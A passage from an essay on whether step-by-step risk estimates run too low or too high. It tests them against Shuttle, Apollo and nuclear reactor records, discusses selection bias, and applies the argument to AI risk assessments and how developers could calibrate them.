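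But the managers didn't get 1 in 100,000 by multiplying probabilities, so their mistake is evidence of official optimism, and we can learn little from it about chained estimates. Feynman also described a safety officer who started from the record of earlier rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. Allowing for better technology and special care, the officer thought 1 in 100 might be achievable. In the 1990s, NASA had contractors analyze the Shuttle component by component, as in a fault tree. They estimated a risk somewhat below 1 in 100 per flight, which is compatible with the record.

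NASA also had a chained estimate that was too pessimistic. According to a story NASA engineers later told, General Electric calculated in the 1960s that the Apollo program had less than a 5 percent chance of landing someone on the Moon and bringing them home. Six of the seven crews that set out to land did so, and all seven returned safely. This chain ended in success, so if the probabilities of its steps were set too low, they made the mission look more dangerous than it was. If the multiple-stage fallacy is a real tendency, it should make any long chain look too unlikely, whether it ends in success or disaster.

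Reactors are a better test, because WASH-1400, the 1975 American study, did use chains. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactors that melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
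| The same events, counted as accidents | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| The five reactors plus earlier partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 in Michigan and Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |
| American reactors only, to 2026 | 1 | About 1 in 5,000 |

All four rates are 4 to 11 times the estimate, but they are weaker evidence against WASH-1400 than they seem. The study analyzed two American plants, whereas Chernobyl had a very different design, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The American record is therefore the fairest comparison, and it contains one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. If WASH-1400 was right, the chance of at least one accident over that many reactor-years was still 22 percent.

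The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the estimate. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would have been only about 4 percent. People deciding whether to build reactors care about every way a reactor can fail, including tsunamis and reckless operators, so an estimate that omits some of these will be too low for their purposes. However, utilities made many plants safer after 1979, so the old accidents may overstate the risk today. The record suggests that the estimate was too low, perhaps by several times, but we can't tell from it whether the cause was poor conditioning, missing routes or bad luck.

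### Which estimates people remember

These cases are also a biased sample. People still discuss Silver's forecast because Trump won. If a six-stage estimate had given Herman Cain a 2 percent chance four years earlier, it would have looked fine and nobody would write about it now.

Suppose forecasters publish 100 chained estimates of 2 percent, and every one is right. There is still an 87 percent chance that at least one of the events happens, which would give critics a vivid example of an estimate that seems to have failed. They would need to know about the other 99 to tell whether the method works. It would be normal for two of the 100 events to happen. Six or more would be good evidence that the estimates were too low, because there is less than a 2 percent chance of that many if the estimates are right.

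The same selection effect applies to accident records. Investigators read old risk estimates after a disaster but rarely go back to those for systems that ran safely. The reactor figures are less affected because they also cover all the years without accidents. But reactors became a standard example partly because they had accidents.

None of this shows that the method is accurate, because when no accident happens, we can't tell whether a low estimate was correct or just lucky. If a plant's true risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year and its owner claims 1 in 100,000, the plant will most likely run for 40 years without an accident that would reveal the mistake.

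### How far this applies to AI

AI risk assessments have almost no track record of their own. Suppose six developers each claim a risk of 1 in 500 a year, and five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 94 percent if the developers are right and 55 percent if the true risk is ten times higher. Those five years would therefore raise the odds of the claimed risk over the higher one by a factor of only 1.7.

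Neither of Anthropic's two upward revisions shows that it had multiplied the step probabilities badly. Anthropic made one of them because it had missed the contractor route. Fischhoff and colleagues would have predicted this, since people reading Anthropic's list had no reason to notice that a route was missing. But two revisions by one company are a small sample, and a selected one, because developers reopen a rating when something goes wrong and seldom when a feared event fails to happen.

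In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast of the success rate for novices using AI models in the laboratory trial was too high, at about five times the actual rate. Success required several things to go right, so this looks like the usual overestimate of the probability of a chain of events, although the forecasters may simply have underestimated how hard laboratory work is. An assessor who used this forecast for that step would have overstated the risk by the same factor.

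The argument that step-by-step estimates come out too low is strongest when the steps are likely, the assessment considers few routes to harm, and one hidden fact could make several steps succeed together. It is weaker when a step is rare for a well-understood physical reason. Nobody can yet say how large the average error is for AI, or even be certain whether the estimates tend to be too low or too high.

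Developers could start to find out whether their estimates are too low by publishing probabilities for steps they can check within months, such as whether outside testers will find a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, or whether staff will fix a reported one within a week. If a developer gave 50 such steps an 80 percent chance each and 48 happened, it would have good evidence that its estimates were too low. If 80 percent was right and the steps were independent, 48 or more would happen only about once in 800 times. The developer would still have learned very little about rare steps such as the theft of a model's weights.
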